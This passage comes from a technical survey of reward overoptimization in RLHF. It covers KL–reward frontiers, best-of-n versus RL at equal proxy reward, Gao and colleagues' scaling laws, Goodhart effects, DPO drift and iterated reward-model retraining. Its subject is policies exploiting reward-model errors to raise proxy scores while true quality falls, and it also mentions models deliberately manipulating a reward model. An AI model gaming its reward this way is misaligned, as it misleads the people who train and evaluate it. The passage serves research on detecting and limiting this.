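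The rewards in the four-response example are sub-Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.5$. At 0.368 nats, the ceiling is a gain of 0.429, and the tilted policy gains 0.4. A better algorithm cannot exceed the ceiling, as Mroueh points out, but a different reference policy might if its rewards had heavier tails. For one such class of rewards, the bound has an extra term that grows in proportion to $K$. The frontier therefore depends on the reference policy and reward model, so methods that start from different models can't all be measured against a single minimum.

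For other distributions the gain has an exact expression, which *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* derives without any assumption about the shape of the rewards:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\lambda \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)\Big]$$

In the example, the two divergences are 0.368 and 0.511, and dividing their sum by 2.197 gives 0.4. When rewards are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the expression reduces to the square-root law.

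### What best-of-n costs

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, gives 1.84 nats for 16 samples and 5.91 for 1,000. To derive it, replace each response's reward with its rank $u$, the fraction of reference responses that score lower. If no two responses tie and each is individually very unlikely, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The highest of $n$ independent draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the KL divergence is

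$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1} \log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the average of $\log u$ under that density is $-1/n$. The reward model's scale drops out entirely. Best-of-16 has the same KL divergence whether the best response is slightly better than the rest or vastly better.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula for best-of-n's KL divergence is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely responses with rewards of 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability $1/2^n$, so its true KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, while the value given by the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

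In the four-response example, which has the same even split between rewards, best-of-4 reaches an average reward of 0.9375 with a true KL of 0.459 nats. With only two reward levels, any reweighting by score is a tilted policy, so best-of-4 is on the frontier and has zero excess KL. The formula gives 0.636 nats, so an experimenter who relied on it would wrongly report an excess of 0.177 nats.

The size of this error depends on the prompt. If no response has a reference probability above $\delta$, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With $\delta$ at one in a million, that limit is 0.0005 nats for 16 samples, but 2 nats for 1,000 samples, which is too loose to help much. The error becomes large once $n is big enough that the top-scoring response appears many times among the samples. When they tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts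 such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers take most of the probability, the formula was already loose at around 20 samples. Long, open-ended answers are less of a problem. Since the formula can only overstate the KL divergence of best-of-n, published reward–KL curves that rely on it can make the method look worse than it is, but not better.

### How close does best-of-n come to the frontier?

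For normally distributed rewards, the best of 16 samples is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The minimum KL divergence for that gain is 1.56 nats, and best-of-16 uses about 0.28 more. The best of 1,000 samples gains 3.24 standard deviations and uses 5.91 nats, compared with a minimum of 5.25. Both excesses are small for a method that needs no training.

Best-of-n looks even closer to optimal when policies are compared by win rate instead of average reward. The win rate is the probability that a policy's response scores higher than a fresh response from the reference policy. It depends only on ranks, so the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by an exponential function of its rank instead of its reward. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derive this optimum for continuous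 rewards and compare it with best-of-n, whose win rate is $n/(n+1)$. The gap is largest at $n = 2$, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy with the same KL divergence wins about 67.6%. The gap shrinks as $n$ grows, and they call best-of-n "essentially optimal" in this sense.

Other ways of filtering are less efficient than best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues also analyse filtering by a threshold. When the threshold accepts the top half of responses, the win rate is 75% at a KL of 0.69 nats, whereas best-of-4 wins 80% of the time at 0.64 nats. However, the threshold method needs only two draws on average, so a developer who cares more about compute than KL might still prefer it.

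A policy with a near-optimal win rate can still have a KL divergence well above the minimum for its average reward, because the average depends on how large the scores are. Chan's adversarial sentence is an extreme case. His threshold filter has a KL of 4.6 nats, while the tilted policy with the same average reward has a KL of only 0.003 nats. Almost all of the filter's KL is therefore excess, even though its ordinary sentences are far better than the tilted policy's. Excess KL measures change that the *proxy* reward did not require, so a low value does not establish that the model does less harm.

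A method can also use more KL than necessary by dividing it poorly among prompts. The identity still holds when KL and reward are averaged over prompts, if the tilted policy uses the same $\lambda$ for all of them. That policy makes large changes on prompts where the reference policy's scores vary widely, and small ones where nearly every response gets the same score. Best-of-n uses roughly the same KL on every prompt with varied answers, even where the reward can barely improve. Suppose rewards are normally distributed on each prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the other half. Using equal KL on every prompt, even with the ideal tilt on each, then takes 25% more KL than using the same $\lambda$ to reach the same average reward.

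Yang and colleagues prove that if the number of samples grows exponentially with the length of the response, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy, divided by the length, goes to zero. The total divergence can still grow, but more slowly than the length. The proof assumes that the model draws each token independently from one fixed distribution and that the reward is a sum of contributions from the tokens. In real language models, each token depends on the earlier ones, and the required number of samples soon becomes impractical. At 0.1 nats per token, a response of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 samples and one of 200 tokens needs 485 million. Their numerical checks are more encouraging for ordinary sample sizes, since best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the tilted policy for every $n$ up to 1,000 on randomly generated distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes.

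Whether real reward models allow the same efficiency has to be measured. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* cites a proof by Verdun and colleagues that best-of-n falls short of the reward frontier at finite $n$, then estimates the gap on two tasks. The estimation method needs no training. It draws responses from the reference policy, scores them, and weights each by $e^{\lambda r}$ to estimate the tilted policy's reward and KL divergence at each $\lambda$. The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model to answer harmful prompts safely, with 10,000 samples per prompt.

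Best-of-n was on or near the estimated frontier throughout, although matching the frontier's upper end took almost 10,000 samples per answer. PPO, GRPO and DPO were well below the frontier at every KL divergence tested, even after an extensive search over their settings, so they had moved further from the reference policy than their rewards required. The paper suggests too few samples per prompt during training as one possible reason but does not settle the question.

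However, weights on 10,000 samples cannot represent a KL divergence above $\log 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats, and the estimate becomes unreliable below that because a few high-scoring samples dominate it. Chan estimated the KL of many RL policies at more than 30 nats. A frontier estimated this way can show that a lightly trained policy has excess KL, but it can't show how much of a 30-nat change was necessary if the policy's reward is higher than that of any reference sample.

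## How do reinforcement learning and best-of-n compare at the same proxy reward?

To test whether RL does more damage than best-of-n at the same proxy reward, an experimenter must judge the results with a gold reward and optimize with both methods until that gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022. Their paper is the starting point for comparing the methods at equal proxy reward because it plots the same runs against both KL divergence and proxy reward, and RL compares very differently with best-of-n in the two plots.

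### The experiment

The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on following instructions. The 6-billion-parameter gold reward model came from the same project. The policy wrote pairs of responses, and Gao and colleagues always marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10% of the comparisons for testing and trained the proxy reward models on the rest. They dropped two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because these did little better than chance.

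They then raised each proxy's score with PPO or with best-of-n. The PPO runs used mostly default settings and had no KL penalty against the initial policy. Best-of-n used up to 1,000 samples per prompt at first and up to 60,000 later.

Best-of-n doesn't need a fresh batch of samples for every $n$. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which uses the same design of a proxy and a gold reward model, gives the formula for reusing one batch. Sort $N$ responses by proxy reward, lowest first. If someone picks $n$ of them at random, response number $i$ is the best of the pick with probability

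$$P_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

because the other $n-1$ responses must all come from the $i-1$ below it. With four responses and $n = 2$, the probabilities from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold reward of best-of-2, and the same four responses also serve for best-of-3.

Comparing a proxy score with a gold score requires a common scale. Gao and colleagues set the initial policy's average to zero and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. They then rescaled each proxy so that the gap between two of its scores matched the gold model's confidence in its preference as closely as possible. With this scaling, the difference between proxy and gold reward measures how far a policy falls short of the proxy's prediction.

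One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. The gold score is this erratic on single questions, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

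### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues describe the average gold reward with one formula for each method. Both use $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$ instead of the KL divergence itself. If rewards are normally distributed, the best attainable gain is proportional to this square root, so a policy on the KL–reward frontier would give a straight line. The measured *proxy* scores did eventually grow roughly in proportion to $d$, though no simple formula fitted them well. The gold scores followed

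$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

For best-of-n, $\alpha$ is the initial slope, the rate at which gold reward rises as optimization begins, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the curve bends down. For RL, $\alpha$ is the gold reward at one nat, where $\log d$ is zero. It can't be the initial slope, because the RL formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$. Gao and colleagues therefore doubt that the formula holds near the origin. They tried a version with $\log(1+d)$, which has a finite slope there, but it extrapolated worse.

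Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

and for RL, $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0$ gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance where it peaks, or four times the KL. RL doesn't lose all of its gain until $e$ times the distance of its own peak, or about 7.4 times the KL.

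To illustrate the two shapes, we can use invented coefficients, with $\alpha = 1$ for best-of-n, $\alpha = 0.6$ for RL, and $\beta = 0.2$ for both.

| KL (nats) | Best-of-n: gold reward | RL: gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | −3.53 | 1.48 |

Best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples, and RL peaks at 54.6 nats. The lower two entries for best-of-n are extrapolated, because reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion samples per answer.

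The best-of-n formula is better supported than the RL formula. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to 1,000 samples, or 6 nats, and it then predicted the results at 60,000 samples, or 10 nats. According to the version of their paper published in 2023, they chose the RL formula after seeing all the data. They tested it only by fitting the coefficients to part of each curve and predicting the rest. The location of the RL peak is also very sensitive to the coefficients, because it depends exponentially on their ratio. In the invented example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from 55 nats to 106.

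The coefficients change smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. For RL, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size and only $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew, so larger proxies allow more optimization before the gold reward starts to fall. More preference data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were close to useless, and training on the same comparisons four times was less effective than having four times as many.

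Policy size had little effect on the KL at which gold reward peaked or on the gap between proxy and gold reward. A 6-billion-parameter policy did start with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and it gained less from optimization. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

### The same runs on two axes

Plotted against KL, RL appears both to improve and to degrade the gold reward more slowly than best-of-n. Lambert puts the difference at about ten times in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. Taken at face value, the plot is similar to the table above: best-of-n seems better for a small KL budget, and RL seems more robust for a large one.

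Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method searches. Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy, and its KL grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$. Each RL step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, so the changes accumulate. Without a penalty, the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The true difference could be slightly larger than the plots show, because the formula Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n's KL is only an upper bound, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also notes.

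At a KL divergence of 6 nats, a best-of-n search is nearly exhausted but an RL run is still at an early stage, which is why Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by KL. OpenAI had already warned in *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a forerunner from April 2022, that "not all nats are equal". In OpenAI's summarization work, RL typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall.

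When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of against KL, the curves for RL and best-of-n looked much more alike. If RL needed exactly ten times as much KL as best-of-n to reach every proxy score and every gold score, the two curves would coincide on this plot even though they would look very different when plotted against KL. The real curves nearly coincide, which suggests that RL appears slow mostly because it accumulates KL that has little to do with either reward.

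The two curves don't coincide completely, though. RL begins with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needs a higher proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Later it peaks at a higher gold reward than best-of-n reaches. Best-of-n therefore has the higher gold reward when the two are compared at a modest proxy reward, but RL does at the proxy reward where it peaks. Gao and colleagues read both differences off the plotted curves and do not quantify either.

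davidad's argument on the Alignment Forum predicted that RL would do worse than filtering at the same score. The early part of the curves fits that prediction and the later part contradicts it. These runs are a fairly demanding test of his view, because without a KL penalty the argument that RL merely reweights responses by score does not apply to them. Christiano had said in the same discussion that without a penalty the two methods seemed "quite similar in practice".

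### Why noise alone can't make the gold reward fall

The simplest explanation for a gap between proxy and gold is noise. Suppose the proxy score is $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the gold reward and $Z$ is an independent error, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues call the resulting shortfall regressional Goodhart and calculate the gold reward to expect from a response with proxy score $\hat x$:

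$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\, \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction at the end is the covariance of $X$ and $\hat X$ divided by the variance of $\hat X$, the same ratio that gave the extra truth per unit of persuasiveness in Marks's model. With means of zero, a gold variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.5, the fraction is 2/3. The average gold reward is therefore 1 at a proxy score of 1.5, and 2 at a proxy score of 3. The formula also holds approximately for other error distributions if the error is always very small.

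The slope is positive as long as $X$ varies. More noise makes it flatter but never negative, so the gold reward keeps rising while falling further behind the proxy. This kind of noise would also give RL and best-of-n the same gold reward at equal proxy reward, provided both reweighted responses purely by score. In the experiment, however, the gold reward began to fall, and the two methods differed slightly.

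Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors break these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart's law applies. Chan's adversarial sentence, which has an ordinary value but an enormous score, is an example of such an error. Gao and colleagues' explanation is mainly extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and the model's scores for those responses mean little.

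They tie this back to the fitted curves. The difference between the slope of the proxy score and $\alpha$ measures regressional Goodhart, and $\beta$ mostly measures extremal Goodhart. On this reading, larger reward models have a smaller $\beta$ because they hold up better on unfamiliar responses. It also gives a prediction about retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during RL. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, $k$ rounds that each cover a distance of $d/k$ end with a gold reward of

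$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

Retraining over $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold reward, so it offsets the loss from extremal Goodhart but not the loss from regressional Goodhart. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because the gold reward would then grow without limit. Gao and colleagues expect it to break down when the rounds become too short.

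A reader of the paper doubted that the effects of Goodhart's law separate this neatly. In reply, Gao and colleagues defended the separation only for noise that satisfies the formula's assumptions, and agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry".

### What a KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues ran a separate set of RL experiments with KL penalties of different strengths, using a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters. The penalty increased the proxy reward that a policy reached at each KL divergence but had no measurable effect on the gold reward. Penalized runs settled at points on the curve of gold reward against KL divergence that an unpenalized run would have reached if stopped early.

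Policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy reward at a given KL, and so less excess KL at a given proxy reward. Their gold reward at a given KL was no higher, so the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other RL runs.

The KL penalty looks even worse at equal proxy reward, at least before gold reward peaks. A penalized run reaches any given proxy reward at a lower KL than an unpenalized one. In these experiments, gold reward depended only on KL and rose with it before the peak, so the penalized run has lower gold reward at the same proxy reward. After the peak, the order would reverse. Two runs of the same algorithm on the same reward model can therefore differ in gold reward at equal proxy reward because their penalties differ. A comparison between RL and another method at equal proxy reward is thus specific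 to the penalty used in the RL run.

It isn't clear why the penalty should widen the gap. PPO already limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which also slows the growth of KL from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues say they don't know why slowing KL growth this way seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. When a reader asked, they guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL and that "those extra steps do something weird".

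The reader had also argued that the result must fail for a sufficiently good proxy. If the proxy matched the gold model everywhere, any increase in proxy reward per nat would increase gold reward per nat equally. Gao and colleagues thought the effect might come entirely from additional exploitation of a flawed proxy and disappear as reward models improved.

This finding deserves the least weight of any in the paper. Gao and colleagues saw it again in other environments, but they also had evidence that it doesn't appear with other training settings, and they said they were less confident in it than in their other findings. Lambert still calls the KL penalty developers' main tool against overoptimization. The two positions are compatible, since a penalty that only stops a run at a sensible point is useful to anyone who has no gold reward for deciding when to stop.

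### Does RL's extra KL matter?

In the forum dispute of December 2022, Buck Shlegeris quoted the paper's finding that the relationship between proxy and gold scores is similar for RL and best-of-n, but he doubted that it would change his or davidad's mind much about the long term. Lawrence Chan agreed with the general point but noted that at equal proxy reward, the RL policy has significantly more KL divergence from the base model.

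davidad objected that this isn't so when training includes a KL penalty against the original model, as he believed OpenAI's did in practice. Chan answered from the paper's own plots: even the penalized runs had a significantly larger KL than best-of-n at the same proxy reward. davidad later marked his objection as one he no longer endorsed.

Chan was right about the data, but a larger KL is a problem only if the additional change does harm. It did little harm to gold reward, which was similar for the two methods at equal proxy reward and peaked higher for RL. However, the gold reward model scores responses to the same kind of instructions that the policy trained on. Its scores don't measure whether RL's additional change made the model worse at unrelated tasks, or whether it replaced many ways of answering with one. When a reader asked how much RL reduces output entropy, a measure of variety,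 Gao and colleagues had no comparison data to hand but said that entropy typically falls roughly linearly during training.

Chan also cited the paper to Erik Jenner as evidence that RL ends up further from the base distribution than best-of-n at equal proxy reward. Jenner replied under Buck's post that he was concerned about the kind of response RL finds, not the distance. He thought that even with the same amount of optimization, RL might find a different kind of response that scores equally well on the proxy but is actually worse. Comparing gold reward at equal proxy reward is the right way to test this, and in this experiment it supported Jenner's hypothesis only slightly, early in training.

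davidad made another objection that the experiment cannot answer. He distinguished the learned score, the human who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, and the judgement that a whole research group would reach with unlimited time to think about one answer. The gold reward model stands in for the clicking human, he wrote, while his concern was the difference between the click and the considered judgement. The riddle about the holes illustrates his point. The gold model gave the pothole sentence a higher score than "A sponge", which is the right answer.

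### What one setup can establish

Gao and colleagues name this mismatch between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their work. The published version adds that the artificial setting can only give a lower bound on overoptimization. The underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size, so the 3-billion-parameter proxy may have done well partly because it is half as large as the gold model. The proxies and the gold model also share the GPT-3 architecture, so they may make the same mistakes, and any error a proxy shared with the gold model would go unnoticed.

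There is even less evidence for the comparison between RL and best-of-n, which covers one RL algorithm at mostly default settings and one family of models on one set of instructions. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar results with WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions. But OpenAI reports that best-of-64 outperformed RL on WebGPT, perhaps partly because it could visit many more websites, so RL may not reach a higher peak than best-of-n on every task.

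Gao and colleagues also expected their laws to fail for more capable systems. None of their models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which they call adversarial Goodhart, and they advised caution in extrapolating to models that can. Policies in 2026 are far more capable than a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, so the fitted coefficients are of little use for predicting when a current model will overoptimize. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward still works for any policy that an experimenter can score with both reward models.

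## What do later overoptimization studies add?

Gao and colleagues found that a proxy trained on more comparisons can be optimized further before gold reward falls, but they found no clean formula for this effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. The effect matters for equal-reward comparisons because a reward model trained on little data can support only a limited gain. Beyond that limit, equal scores from the reward model tell us little about the quality of the two methods being compared.

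### How much gain can the data support?

Their model has a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For any prompt, each response in the pool is a suitable answer with probability $p$. The trainers receive $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses, and whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the prompt. They then choose a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $K$ nats. The reference policy ignores rewards, so its average reward is $\mu$. No policy can gain more than

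$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit on KL is the square-root ceiling for normally distributed rewards. The limit on data comes from counting. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and reveal nothing about the others, so choosing any other response gains nothing on average. About $2pM$ of the compared responses suit the prompt, and no policy can do better than always picking the best of those. Let $Z$ be the gain from that pick, or zero if they are all below average. An exponential of a maximum is never larger than the sum of the exponentials, so for any $t > 0$

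$$\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(tZ)\big] \le (1+2pM)\,\exp\!\big(t^2\sigma^2/2\big)$$

The exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials, so $\exp(t\,\mathbb{E}[Z])$ obeys the same bound. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ bounds the average gain by $\log(1+2pM)/t + t\sigma^2/2$. Minimizing this over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

This argument doesn't depend on how the trainers use the comparisons, so it applies to any algorithm. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes close to the limit. They rank $\sqrt{2M}$ responses by comparing every pair, then pick the highest-ranked suitable response from a random subset of about $e^K$. For large $K$ and $M$, the gain approaches the same expression with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1+2pM)$. The logarithm of $\sqrt{M}$ is half that of $M$, so when the amount of data is the constraint, the two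 bounds differ by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ for very large $M$. The gap is wider for smaller datasets if $p$ is well below 1.

The ceiling therefore rises very slowly with more data. If every response suits every prompt ($p = 1$) and KL is unlimited, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. They used a 4-billion-parameter model to sample 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then paired the responses to get 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. Smaller datasets had the same number of comparisons per prompt but fewer prompts, down to two. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that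 each proxy reached.

For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. The fits were about as good when the exponentially tilted policy replaced best-of-n. When noise changed a third of the labels, the line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ still explained 95–96% of the variance.

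These results are good evidence for slow, logarithmic growth but much weaker evidence for the square-root law. A straight line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and it explained slightly more than the square-root law did when labels were noisy. $\log M$ only ranges from 6.4 to 12.6 in these results, and over that range its square root increases nearly linearly with it. However, statistical tests favoured the square-root law for the two larger proxies.

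The theory also leaves out generalization, which is most of what a reward model does. It assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, but all the test prompts in the experiment were new, so the proxies had to generalize. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough measure of how well preferences carry over between prompts, but nobody can look up its value for a real dataset.

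### At what proxy reward should training stop?

Aouad and colleagues give their advice as a KL budget, which should grow like $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For an equal-reward comparison, the budget has to become a proxy reward. If the reference policy's proxy scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, a policy on the KL–reward frontier gains $s\sqrt{2K}$. Setting $K$ to the point where the data limit takes over gives a stopping point of

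$$\text{proxy gain} = s\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$$

With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, this is 4.2 standard deviations above the reference policy's average. The lower bound gives only 2.0, so the formula is too loose to set a stopping point by itself. It is more useful for predicting how a known stopping point moves with more data. Suppose human judges find that quality peaks at a proxy gain of 3.5 standard deviations, which takes about 6.1 nats on the frontier. Ten times as much data adds 2.3 nats under the upper bound and half that under the lower one. If the peak moves with the bounds, it ends up between 3.8 and 4.1 standard deviations.

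A limit on proxy reward also suits RL better than a limit on KL. RL policies have a lot of excess KL, so a KL limit of $\log(pM)$ nats could end a run long before it has used the information in the comparisons. However, the experiments did not include RL training, so applying the law to RL goes beyond the evidence.

The theory includes no mechanism that would make gold reward fall. Its ideal proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so any policy's average proxy reward equals its average gold reward. Both level off together when the data runs out. A real proxy's score keeps climbing because the reward model makes errors that the policy can exploit.

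### Overoptimization without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO and similar methods also overoptimize, even though these methods don't train against a reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-probability ratios. They used seven values of $\beta$ to produce a range of KL divergences, and GPT-4 judged each model's summaries against those in the dataset.

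For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Many runs with weak regularization did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so repeated training on the same pairs can't explain why they then declined.

Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but they don't show that direct methods resemble RL more than best-of-n.

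This seems to happen because preference pairs constrain a policy very loosely. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible responses. The dataset compares the first two responses twice, and each is preferred once. If those two responses start out equally likely, DPO's loss is lowest whenever they end up equally likely. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them meets this condition, but so can one that almost always gives the third response, which appears in neither comparison.

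*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* traces the drift to DPO's regularization. Near the start of training, the loss is approximately a term that favours preferred responses plus a squared penalty on the log-ratios. If the responses come from the current policy, the gradient of this penalty points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence. With stored responses, the two gradients align only while the policy stays near the reference. In a four-action example, they diverged as $\beta$ became small and could point in opposing directions. The paper proposes reweighting each stored pair by how likely its responses are under the current policy and clipping extreme weights.

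### Online and offline training at equal KL

If this explanation is right, fresh samples should help. Tang and colleagues tested this directly by training policies with offline and online versions of IPO that shared the same loss. The offline version used a stored set of preference pairs. The online version sampled two responses from the current policy at each step and used a proxy preference model, trained on the stored pairs, to label the better one. An 11-billion-parameter model provided the gold preferences, while the policies and proxies had 770 million parameters.

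The four datasets covered summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. On each one, online training generally had the higher win rate at equal KL and reached a higher peak. The gap between the peaks was larger for summaries and helpful dialogue than for the other two. Tuning is unlikely to explain the result, because the offline results pooled runs with several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, while the online results used a single configuration.

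A comparison at equal KL can mislead if one method accumulates more KL in directions that don't affect quality. Offline training might do this, which would stretch its curve along the KL axis but wouldn't lower its peak. The difference in peaks is therefore stronger evidence for online training than the difference at any particular KL.

To explain the gap between online and offline training, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run and trained the offline version on them in random order. The same data in its original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. The shuffled data gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online result. Training offline on pairs from the finished online policies, which had very high win rates, didn't close the gap either. A small amount of shuffling did no harm,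 so the samples only need to come from roughly the current policy.

### Can DPO's implicit reward be the matched score?

To compare DPO with RL at equal reward, an experimenter needs a score for the DPO policy. The obvious candidate is its implicit reward, the scaled log-ratio that stands in for a reward in DPO's loss. On the policy's own responses, however, the average of this quantity is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

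Matching two DPO runs with the same $\beta$ on this average would just be a comparison at equal KL.

Using the dataset's preferred responses instead doesn't help. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the reference policy has usually trained on those responses, so their average log-ratio is roughly minus KL(reference ‖ policy), which means it falls as training moves the policy away from the reference. In their experiments, the win rate first rose and then dropped as this average fell, so neither a high nor a low value indicates a better model.

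One could also match methods on accuracy, meaning how often the implicit reward ranks the preferred response first. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between this accuracy and win rate among models of the same size. Tang and colleagues found that offline policies reached 60–70% accuracy on the preference data while online policies stayed slightly below 50%, yet the online policies wrote better responses.

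The better option is to score every method's responses with a separate reward model trained on the same pairs. This still doesn't treat the methods equally, because the RL policy was trained against that model and the DPO policy wasn't. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) selected responses with one reward model and rescored them with others trained on the same preferences. The rescored responses got lower scores, especially when the second model came from a different pretraining run. An RL policy's score is probably inflated in a similar way. At equal proxy reward, a DPO policy could have the higher gold reward simply because it wasn't trained against the scorer.

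### Retraining the reward model

A team can also collect new comparisons from the optimized policy and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round they used the latest policy to generate pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, labelled the pairs with the gold model, trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO.

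In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and fell below its starting level, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high KL. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, though most versions gained little after the third and some overoptimization remained throughout. Training the reward model on all the data collected so far worked best. The last reward model therefore had four times as many comparisons as the first, so part of the improvement comes from having more data. But versions that kept the dataset at a constant size also did much better than a single round, which suggests that fresh samples themselves help.

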